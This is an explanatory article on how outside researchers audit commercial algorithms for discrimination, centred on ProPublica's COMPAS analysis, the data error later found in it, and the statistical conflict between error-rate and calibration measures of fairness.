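# How outsiders audit commercial algorithms for discrimination, from ProPublica's COMPAS investigation onward

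## What an outside audit is and how to read its numbers

An outside audit is a test of an algorithm by people who neither built it nor work for its owner. Companies sell algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, rank job applicants, set insurance premiums and select who sees an advertisement. The vendor is the company that builds and sells the system, and the user is the court, employer or insurer that applies it to people. Neither usually lets anyone else inspect the system. The audits discussed here test whether a system disadvantages a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Researchers were running such tests by 2012, but ProPublica's 2016 study of the COMPAS risk score made them widely known.

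Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, complain that people now use "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm. *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of the practice, limits the term to evaluations that are independent of a system's development and serve to hold someone accountable. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, describe the usual technique as querying an algorithm repeatedly, observing its outputs, and inferring from them how it works and what effects it has.

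### Why the algorithm is closed, and what stays visible

Trade secrecy is the main obstacle. Internet companies treat their algorithms as valuable property (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014, *Auditing Algorithms*), and they also worry that spammers would exploit published rules. Even Reddit, which had released most of its code, kept part of its vote-counting secret because of spammers. Websites' terms of service are another obstacle, since they often forbid automated collection of pages, even those anyone can read.

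Governments can force companies to disclose how their systems work. Staff at American Airlines, which ran the SABRE reservation system, noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to favour American's own flights. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

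Published code may still leave the important questions unanswered. X, formerly Twitter, has voluntarily released much of the program that picks posts for its users, about 615,000 lines. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the live system backwards from the user's screen and reached 13 dead ends, where the code relies on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

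Most auditors therefore make do with black-box access. They can see a system's outputs, such as a defendant's score, the order of a list of candidates or a quoted price, and can sometimes choose its inputs, but they cannot see its code, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Outputs can still reveal disparities that a list of inputs would hide. An algorithm that never receives a person's race may receive a proxy for it, such as a postcode, which carries information about group membership without naming it. Companies often change these systems without notice, so an audit describes the system only as it was on the days of the test.

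### From landlords to platforms

Audits for discrimination were in use long before anyone applied them to software. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination that no civil rights statute yet prohibited, and used the findings to persuade people. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for large audits of the housing market. The core of the method is the paired test, in which two applicants who differ only in a sign of group membership approach the same landlord or employer, and the researcher compares how they fare.

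Live testers are never quite alike, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it, so researchers began using invented letters and CVs. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending four CVs to each employer. CVs with typically white names drew about 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. One weakness of this method is that a name can hint at social class as well as race. The method also involves deceiving employers, although courts have accepted such studies as lawful, according to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023).

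Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this approach to audit Internet platforms. They noted that the housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an algorithm audit usually singles out one company. That makes an algorithm audit closer to investigative reporting, and they expected the companies to fight back.

They described five designs. In a code audit, the researcher obtains the program and reads it. They doubted that this would reveal much, because discrimination isn't visible in any single line of code and the harm may appear only when the program runs on particular data. A survey of users asks people what a platform showed them, or has them share their search results. This doesn't disturb the platform, but memories are unreliable, the sample must contain enough people from each group, and the survey can't show why one group got worse results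 than another.

Scraping means sending a platform repeated automatic requests and saving the replies. It suits public information but has the same difficulty identifying causes. Simulated users, which researchers call sock puppets, are programs that pose as people. They let the researcher vary one trait at a time, as with the CVs, but they require deception and put false data into a working system. In an audit with recruited users, paid or volunteer testers do what the programs would have done.

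Sandvig and colleagues thought recruiting users was the most promising of the five designs, largely because automating an audit risked violating US computer-crime law and platforms' terms of service. Researchers have mostly automated their audits anyway. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2025) reviewed 176 published audits of online platforms. Researchers scraped a platform without imitating any particular kind of user in 87 audits, imitated users with chosen traits in 48, and recruited people in 32. Only one was a code audit, and it examined news apps whose code was already public. Ten used a design missing from the 2014 list, in which the auditor becomes a customer and uses the platform's own tools, and all ten studied ad delivery.

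The 2014 scheme was designed for websites that anyone can visit. Outsiders cannot enter a made-up defendant into a court's risk-scoring tool, so audits of such tools usually start from records of decisions about real people.

### The measures, on 200 invented borrowers

Suppose a lender tests an algorithm on 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The algorithm marks each person as high or low risk. During the test, the lender ignores the marks, lends to everybody, and waits to see who defaults.

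| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, defaulted | 30 | 15 |
| High risk, repaid | 20 | 10 |
| Low risk, defaulted | 10 | 15 |
| Low risk, repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. If the lender approved only low-risk applicants, the rate would be 50 percent in group A and 75 percent in group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, which for group A is 50/75, or 0.67. Bertrand and Mullainathan's result gives the same ratio, since one group received 50 percent more callbacks than the other. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline for hiring, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, so an employer whose screening software produced a ratio of 0.67 would be expected to explain it.

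The rule belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind its part of them. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rule's arithmetic also appears outside the guidelines. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that New York City requires audits of certain hiring tools to report impact ratios.

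An impact ratio also depends on where in the process the auditor measures it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5 percent of registrants and 49.8 percent of people hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But at the shortlisting stage, the ratio between the sexes was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs, gaps that the overall figures don't show.

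Unlike the other measures, selection rates don't account for who went on to default. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome actually occurs, here 40 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B.

The false positive rate is the share of repaying borrowers whom the algorithm marked as high risk. In group A that is 20 of 60, or 33 percent; in group B it is 10 of 70, or 14 percent. The false negative rate is the share of defaulting borrowers whom the algorithm marked as low risk. In group A that is 10 of 40, or 25 percent; in group B it is 15 of 30, or 50 percent. If the lender rejected everyone marked as high risk, a reliable borrower in group A would be more than twice as likely as one in group B to be denied a loan.

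Positive predictive value is the share of people marked high risk who did default. It is 60 percent in both groups (30 of 50 in group A and 15 of 25 in group B). A system is calibrated across groups if, for every score, the probability of the outcome is the same in each group. This system is calibrated, because the default rate among people marked low risk is also the same in both groups, at 20 percent (10 of 50 in group A and 15 of 75 in group B).

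A critic can say that the algorithm wrongly flags reliable people in group A at more than twice the rate of group B, and the vendor can answer that a high-risk mark is equally accurate in both groups. Both are correct, because the critic divides by the number of reliable people in each group and the vendor divides by the number marked high-risk. The first thing to check about any percentage in an audit is therefore which people are in its denominator.

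Real systems can fail on calibration too. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that the risk estimates overstated women's chance of default. Earlier work on subprime credit scores had found the same. The researchers had to infer each borrower's race and sex from other data, because US law bars lenders from collecting such information except for mortgages. Errors in that inference affect every comparison between the groups.

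None of these measures is itself a legal test. In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. EU law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination.

### Which systems researchers have audited

Most published audits are not about discrimination. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits and classed 21 under discrimination and 29 under distortion, a category that includes partisan search results and misinformation. Only four dealt with criminal justice. In a later and larger review by Urman and colleagues, distortion accounts for more than two thirds of the studies in every year since 2018.

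Audits concentrate on a few companies. Of the 176 audits in that review, 67 examined Google Search and 31 YouTube, while Instagram and LinkedIn had no more than two each. A hundred used data from the United States and 24 from Germany, the next most common country. Three quarters worked in English and none in Hindi. Among the 46 studies that looked at groups of people, 38 considered gender, nearly always as two categories, while 17 considered race, 17 age and three religion. The review left out systems that the public cannot use directly, so these figures would not include audits of a court's risk score.

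Even fewer audits are published outside rich countries. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of working systems in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Some audits are never made public. Eticas, which produced the count, finished one in 2020 on a national system that scores 3.9 million children for welfare risk, and the report is still unreleased. Amnesty International tried to audit a government data-matching system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. Eticas audits systems for clients and wants funders to require more audits, so it has an interest in showing that they are scarce. But even a count several times higher would be small compared with the 234 public-sector algorithms that researchers have documented in Latin America alone.

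The imbalance probably affects the products as well as the literature. Companies have fixed some of the faults that audits exposed, and *Empire Amplifier* (2026) infers that the fixes have mainly benefited Western users.

### Observing decisions or choosing inputs

An auditor who works from real decisions can see what happened to real people and, if the records include later outcomes, can calculate every measure in the lending example. But the auditor cannot hold everything else equal. A gap in selection rates between two groups could come from the algorithm, from differences in income, work history or other characteristics, or from an earlier step that determined who applied. Outcome records are also incomplete because real lenders, unlike the invented one, do not lend to everybody. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* relied on loans the company had made, so it could assess the price of loans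 but not the decision to approve them.

When the auditor chooses the inputs, these strengths and weaknesses are reversed. If paired applications differ only in the name, and enough pairs show the same gap, the name caused it. But invented applicants never repay or default, so the auditor can't calculate a base rate or a false positive rate, or check calibration. The auditor gets only selection rates and their ratio, usually for one step of a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer.

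Even a clean experiment does not explain why a name affected the result. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest record appeared far more often beside Black-sounding ones. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) notes that someone might have aimed the advertisements that way, or the system might have learned the pattern from what people searched for and clicked on.

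An auditor can choose the inputs and still count errors if the right answers exist before the test begins. For example, an auditor can test a face-analysis program on photographs of people whose sex is already known, and count how often it gets the sex wrong for each group. When a program predicts whether someone will repay a loan or commit a crime, there is no right answer yet, so the auditor has to wait for records of what real people did.

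## ProPublica's study of the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica journalists compared the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records, and published their method and results in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Among people with no new arrest within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

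### The score and its vendor

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded its vendor, Northpointe, in 1989. According to *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which brought the findings to a wide readership, Brennan wanted to improve on an older Canadian score, the Level of Service Inventory. The founders sold Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, to the Toronto conglomerate Constellation Software in 2011.

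The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in others from criminal records. One item is about whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, and another is about how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. No item is about race. The software calculates a raw number and then converts it to a score from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population (Rudin, Wang and Coker, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, 2020). A score of 8 therefore doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

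It isn't clear how many of the 137 items affect the risk score. Shortly before publication, Northpointe told the journalists that the formula uses education and employment but refused to share the calculations. In 2018 the company said that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire measures a person's needs (equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*). Rudin and colleagues, using the company's documentation, describe the score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and a few subscales, each combining several questions. The two descriptions are close if each subscale counts as one input.

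Broward County's sheriff adopted COMPAS in 2008, hoping to relieve an overcrowded jail without building another. COMPAS cost about $22,000 a year. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, and judges saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. The county did not use them in sentencing, though courts in some other states did.

Very little research had tested such scores for racial bias. Researchers at Florida State University had studied COMPAS in Broward in 2010 and found it equally accurate for different races, but they had not checked whether it made the same kinds of mistake about each. Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had checked this for another score, the Level of Service Inventory, in a small 2006 study. He found that it wrongly classed 42.7 percent of Black men in a work-release programme as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of white men. Whiteacre urged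 prisons to check their own scores with a simple table of predictions against outcomes, and ProPublica adopted that approach.

### From public records to a data file

The journalists chose Broward because it is large, used COMPAS before trial, and lies in a state with strong open-records laws. After a public-records request, the sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica discarded assessments made at parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.

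To find out whether these people were arrested again, the team downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period up to 1 April 2016. It also collected jail and prison records, because people have little opportunity to be arrested again while incarcerated. The team used the sheriff's race classification, which lists Hispanic people separately from Black and white people.

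The team linked scores to criminal records by first name, last name and date of birth, as the Florida State researchers had done. Misspelt names and wrong dates produced some false matches. The team found errors in 15 of 400 randomly sampled cases, or 3.75 percent, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. An error rate that low couldn't produce a twofold gap between the races unless the errors were heavily concentrated in one group.

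ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years of the assessment. The two-year period came from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which says that the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony in that time. The team left out traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for crimes that predated the assessment. Many minor offences still counted, such as driving with an expired licence.

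Finally, ProPublica decided to count every score from 5 to 10 as higher risk, because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

### The error rates

These are the results for Black and white defendants, from a file of 7,214 people of all races.

| | Black, low | Black, higher | White, low | White, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
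| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest within two years | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

The top row gives the false positive rate. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a higher-risk score, or 44.8 percent (the published article rounds it to 44.9), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, or 23.5 percent. The bottom row gives the false negative rate. Of the 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest, 532 had a low score, or 28.0 percent, compared with 461 of the 966 white defendants with a new arrest, or 47.7 percent.

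The higher-risk columns give the positive predictive value, which is 63 percent for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent for white defendants (505 of 854). The groups look much alike on this measure, and Northpointe based its defence of the score on figures of this kind.

The gap in false positives remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk, leaving out medium scores. The false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a wider gap in relative terms. For COMPAS's separate violent crime score, the rates were 38 and 18 percent.

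The journalists were less careful in describing the score's overall accuracy. Angwin and colleagues wrote that it correctly predicted recidivism 61 percent of the time and called this somewhat better than a coin flip. But 61 percent is the positive predictive value, the share of all defendants labelled higher risk who had a new arrest. The fair comparison is with labelling people higher risk at random, which would have been right 45 percent of the time, because that share of everyone in the file had a new arrest. Similarly, only 20 percent of those with a higher score for violence were later arrested for a violent crime, but that was nearly twice the 11 percent rate for everyone in that file.

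A better test of accuracy is to take two defendants at random and check whether the one who reoffended sooner had the higher risk category. ProPublica estimated that the categories ranked such pairs correctly 63.6 percent of the time, with almost the same accuracy for Black and white defendants. Northpointe had reported 68 percent in its own 2009 study. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *Science Advances* that people with no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In response, equivant said the finding confirmed the score's validity.

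A difference between the sexes in the data drew less attention. Of the women with a high score, 47.5 percent reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. The same label meant a lower risk for a woman, so the score was not calibrated by sex. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward didn't use it.

### A mistake in the data

ProPublica published its data along with the article, and the file became a standard test set for research on fair algorithms. Nobody reported a serious mistake in it until three years later, when Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates when people in the file were scored. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The file still included 998 people scored after that date, all of whom had reoffended.

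The cause was a rule that kept anyone with either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. People scored late in 2014 therefore stayed in the file only if police arrested them again. Removing the 998 people lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The table shows the other changes.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
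| People in file | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Recidivism rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest and all 998 had one. The false negative rate barely changes, because the extra recidivists had a similar mix of scores to the other recidivists. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The positive predictive value, which matters more to the vendor's case, drops by 8 percentage points for Black defendants and 10 for white defendants. In the corrected data, about half of the white defendants with a higher-risk score had no new arrest.

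Northpointe used the same faulty file in its published rebuttal without noticing the problem, as did two criminal justice academics and a court administrator in a separate critique. Barenstein also found that the file omits the last 756 people by identification number, for no stated reason, although many of them had been scored early enough to belong in it. Barenstein left them out too, to keep the comparison simple, so the corrected figures don't show whether including them would change the results.

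The pattern has also appeared outside Broward County. The Marshall Project's *Can Racist Algorithms Be Fixed* (2019) describes a test of a different tool on more than 175,000 people. Among those who were not arrested again, the tool classed almost a quarter of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 17 percent of Hispanic defendants and 10 percent of white defendants. Nobody had used that tool for real decisions, so its scores could not have influenced the outcomes.

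### Where "45 percent more likely" comes from

Error rates leave open why Black defendants had higher scores. They may have been younger or had longer records. ProPublica therefore fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each of several characteristics changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed. The outcome here was a medium or high score. The characteristics were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. With *p* as the probability of a medium or high score, the model for 6,172 defendants begins:

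log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.526 + 0.477 × Black + 0.269 × prior offences + …

The variable "Black" equals 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one. Its coefficient of 0.477 is on a logarithmic scale, and raising *e* to that power gives an odds ratio of 1.61. Other things equal, a Black defendant's odds of a medium or high score were 61 percent higher than a white defendant's.

Odds are not probabilities, though. Odds of 1 to 4, for instance, mean a probability of 1 in 5. Turning an odds ratio into a ratio of probabilities requires a starting probability, *p*₀, and the formula is:

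ratio of probabilities = odds ratio / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ × odds ratio)

D-Lab, a data-science centre at Berkeley, reran the analysis and shows this step in code (*Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*). The calculation starts with a white man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no new arrest, because every variable in the model is zero for him. His odds are *e* to the power −1.526, or 0.217, which is a probability of 17.9 percent. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the odds are 0.217 × 1.61, or 0.35, which is a probability of 25.9 percent. Dividing 25.9 by 17.9 gives 1.45, which is where "45 percent more likely" comes from.

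That figure applies to only one kind of defendant, although ProPublica reported it as a comparison between Black and white defendants in general. If both men have five prior offences, the same model gives the Black defendant a 57 percent probability of a higher score and the white defendant 45 percent, which makes the Black defendant 26 percent more likely to get one. With ten prior offences, he is 10 percent more likely. The odds ratio is 1.61 in every case, so it is safer to quote.

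The coefficient of 0.477 measures the difference between Black and white defendants' scores that remains after the regression accounts for the other listed characteristics. It is not a weight inside COMPAS, which receives no information about race. If Black defendants in Broward were more often unemployed, and unemployment raised the score, the race coefficient would include that effect. It would also include any error in how the regression handles age.

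### Reconstructing a secret formula

Rudin and colleagues criticize how the regression handles age. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so its model treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. COMPAS may score them differently. If it does, and Black defendants tend to be younger within a band, the model will attribute some of the effect of youth to race.

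Without the formula, the researchers had to infer the role of age from the scores. They assumed that every ingredient apart from the two age variables can only raise a person's raw score. The lowest score at any given age should then belong to someone with a clean record and no other risk factors, so the lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age traces the effect of age alone. That edge was curved, although Northpointe's documentation implies a straight line. For the violence score, Rudin and colleagues estimate that each additional year lowers the raw score by 0.205 up to about age 22, and by 0.070 from there to about 35. The steepest part of the curve therefore falls within one of the three age bands.

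They then subtracted the estimated age effect and tried to predict the rest of each score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race improved the predictions only slightly. With their most accurate method, the typical error for the general score fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, and that ProPublica's regression had led it to a false conclusion.

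The criticism of the age bands is persuasive, but the conclusion about race goes beyond the evidence. A characteristic can shift a group's average while barely improving individual predictions, so a small gain in accuracy doesn't rule out a racial gap. The researchers also had none of the 12 questionnaire items on education and work or the 10 on substance abuse, so they had to assume that, at most ages, someone in the data had the lowest possible score on these. They accept that only the vendor could confirm their reconstruction.

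Other reconstructions have the same limitation. Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin tried to explain COMPAS scores with linear models, and Sarah Tan and colleagues used a more flexible model that allows curved relationships. Rudin and colleagues object that both teams worked only with the variables in ProPublica's file. If age is correlated with a questionnaire answer missing from that file, the model's estimate of the effect of age will include the effect of that answer.

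Even if the criticism of ProPublica's regression is entirely correct, it doesn't affect the error rates, because calculating them requires no assumption about age. But Rudin and colleagues also found that a score based only on age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. A large gap in false positives can therefore arise without a complicated formula or any question about a person's family and friends, though this doesn't settle whether a court should accept that gap.

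The same study found individual scores that are hard to explain. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score for violence. Angwin and colleagues had found a similar case, a shoplifter with a score of 3 who had spent five years in a Massachusetts prison. He guessed that Broward hadn't counted it. Such scores could come from typing errors, missing records or the formula itself, and outsiders can't tell which. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, about three quarters of 137-item questionnaires will contain at least one mistake, though many of these mistakes wouldn't affect the risk score if it uses only six inputs.

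### A causal estimate from 2026

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) claim to settle the question that the regression left open. Their reanalysis, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, uses three methods designed to estimate cause and effect. One gives extra weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their racial group, until the groups resemble each other. Another pairs each Black person with a similar person of another race and discards those without a match. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to divide people into small sets with similar characteristics, then compares scores by race within each set. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that being Black raises a person's risk score by 12 to 19 percent, depending on the method.

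All three methods assume that the data include everything, apart from race, that both differs between the groups and affects the score. That assumption looks doubtful here. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables contains no count of prior arrests or offences. It has sex, year of birth, marital status, language, legal and custody status, and a few administrative fields. If Black defendants in Broward had longer records on average, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's summary of the earlier debate suggests, these methods would attribute the resulting difference in scores to race. ProPublica's regression, despite its trouble with age, did include prior offences. The 2026 list also includes the recommended level of supervision, which is probably based on the score, and controlling for a consequence of the score would distort the estimate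 further.

The authors also argue that algorithms like COMPAS make existing bias worse. They trained their own model on the Broward data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be classed as high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The authors acknowledge that this tests a common type of model rather than COMPAS itself, but infer that COMPAS probably amplifies bias at least as much. The inference is weak because the file they describe as COMPAS's training data, which the sheriff released, contains scores that COMPAS had already produced. Their model learned to imitate those scores and exaggerated the racial gap in them. The data Northpointe used to develop the formula have never been public, so nobody outside the company can compare the racial gap in those data with the gap in COMPAS's scores.

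### What the records leave out

None of these analyses shows how much the scores changed what happened to defendants. Judge John Hurley, who handled most of Broward's release hearings, told Angwin and colleagues that the scores had been useful at first but that he hadn't relied on them for a couple of years. In one case, he raised bond from $0 to $1,000 each for two 18-year-olds who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS had rated one high risk and the other medium. Hurley could not remember whether the scores had influenced his decision.

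Across the county, people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but they may also have been poorer and less able to pay a bond. It is more convincing to compare people just above and below the cutoff between two risk categories, who should be nearly alike except for the label. According to Barenstein, Bo Cowgill did this with the Broward data and found that the label made a noticeable difference. Barenstein was unsure whether Cowgill had corrected the faulty file.

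Wisconsin supplies a clearer example, from a sentencing court. Judge James Babler rejected a plea deal that would have sent Paul Zilly to jail for one year for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, and gave him two years in prison after seeing his COMPAS scores. Brennan, who had helped create the software, later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler cut the term to 18 months and said that he would probably have chosen that length without the score. (Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, took his objection to COMPAS to the state's Supreme Court.)

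A more basic limitation of the outcome measure is that an arrest is only a rough sign of a crime. Some people in the "no new arrest" row committed crimes that police never discovered, and some in the other row were innocent. The criminal records also came only from Broward, so an arrest in Miami would generally not have been counted. If police were quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the data would exaggerate Black recidivism relative to white recidivism, and a score that predicted arrests perfectly would still overstate the difference in crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make this point, which doesn't depend on their causal estimates. More arrest data wouldn't help, because every record begins with a decision by the police.

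### COMPAS and risk scores now

COMPAS is still on the market. equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments*, an undated product page, promotes it as a nationally validated assessment. A brochure from equivant (2017) on the website of Wisconsin's corrections department offers versions for women and for people about to leave prison. Neither document shows how many agencies use COMPAS or for which decisions. The last detailed account is from 2016, when Angwin and colleagues reported that Wisconsin used COMPAS throughout its prison system and that judges in nearly all New York counties received the assessments at sentencing.

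Other suppliers have entered the field. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan's corrections department planned a trial, starting on 1 December 2026, of a system built with the non-profit Recidiviz. The system will use continually updated data to help set prisoners' security levels, which affect how freely they can move and which courses they can take. The department expects its predictions of violence to become about 30 percent more accurate, but its announcement does not explain how the department arrived at that number.

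## Why ProPublica and the vendor could both be right about the figures

ProPublica and Northpointe worked from the same Broward County records but disagreed mainly about which percentage shows bias. ProPublica relied on error rates, and Northpointe on positive predictive value. By early 2017, researchers had proved that when two groups have different rearrest rates, a score with the same positive predictive value for both must have unequal error rates, unless it predicts perfectly.

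### A score should mean the same for everyone

Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a technical report by its co-founder Tim Brennan and two colleagues. Equivant's summary, *Response to ProPublica*, objected that ProPublica's error rates did not account for the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffend. Using what it considered the correct statistics, the company found its scores for general and violent crime equally accurate for both races.

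The principle behind this reply is easy to defend, because a judge who sees a score of 7 has to decide what to do with the defendant without knowing whether they will reoffend. If a 7 meant a 60 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants and 45 percent for Black defendants, a judge who took the number at face value would be too harsh on one group or too lenient on the other. If a 7 means the same for everyone, the judge can ignore race when reading the score. False positive rates, by contrast, are calculated by grouping people according to whether they reoffended, which nobody knows at the time of the decision.

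Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, made the fuller case in a journal of the US federal courts, without endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing. They took their definition of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. A difference in average scores is not bias in itself. They applied this definition to the COMPAS scores of 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data.

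| COMPAS label | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Each label meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both races, though where the two differed it slightly understated the chance for Black defendants. The scores put 69 percent of pairs of white defendants and 70 percent of pairs of Black defendants in the right order. Adding race to a regression that already included a defendant's score, age and sex barely improved the prediction. The racial difference was larger for violent crime, where a high score meant a 47 percent chance of a new arrest for Black defendants and 38 percent for white defendants.

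Flores and colleagues also worried about what would replace the scores. Decades of research had found statistical predictions more accurate than unaided professional judgement. The researchers feared that one news story would ruin a rare chance to reduce the prison population.

Their objections to ProPublica's error rates are less convincing. They complained that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores, but their own table confirms ProPublica's finding that the relative gap in false positives widens when only high scores are counted. They also pointed out that Northpointe had developed these scales for people on probation, not people awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, where judges saw the scores before trial, but an audit has to test a system on the people it is used on.

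### How the base rate links the two measures

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova worked out how the competing figures depend on each other. She started from the same four counts that ProPublica used: people with and without a new arrest, each group divided into low and higher risk.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them reoffend. The score correctly flags all of these except the false negatives, which makes *pN*(1 − FNR) people, where FNR is the false negative rate. The positive predictive value, PPV, fixes how many wrong flags accompany each correct one, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. At a PPV of 0.60, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false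 positive rate, FPR:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This relationship follows from arithmetic on four counts, so it holds however the score works and would also hold for a judge's guesses. ProPublica's original figures fit it, apart from rounding.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, *p* | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
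| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| FPR, the product of the three rows above | 0.448 | 0.235 |

Suppose Northpointe had built a score with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.60 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for both races. Of 1,000 Black defendants, 514 would reoffend and the score would flag 334 of them. To have a PPV of 0.60, it would also have to flag 223 of the 486 who wouldn't reoffend, a false positive rate of 46 percent. Of 1,000 white defendants, 394 would reoffend and the score would flag 256 of them. It would also have to flag 171 of the 606 who wouldn't reoffend, a false positive rate of 28 percent. No change to the questionnaire or the formula can close this gap while the base rates, the PPV and the false negative rate stay as they are.

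Barenstein's correction to the data lowers the base rates to about 43 and 30 percent, but the problem remains. With the same PPV and false negative rate, the false positive rates would be about 33 and 19 percent.

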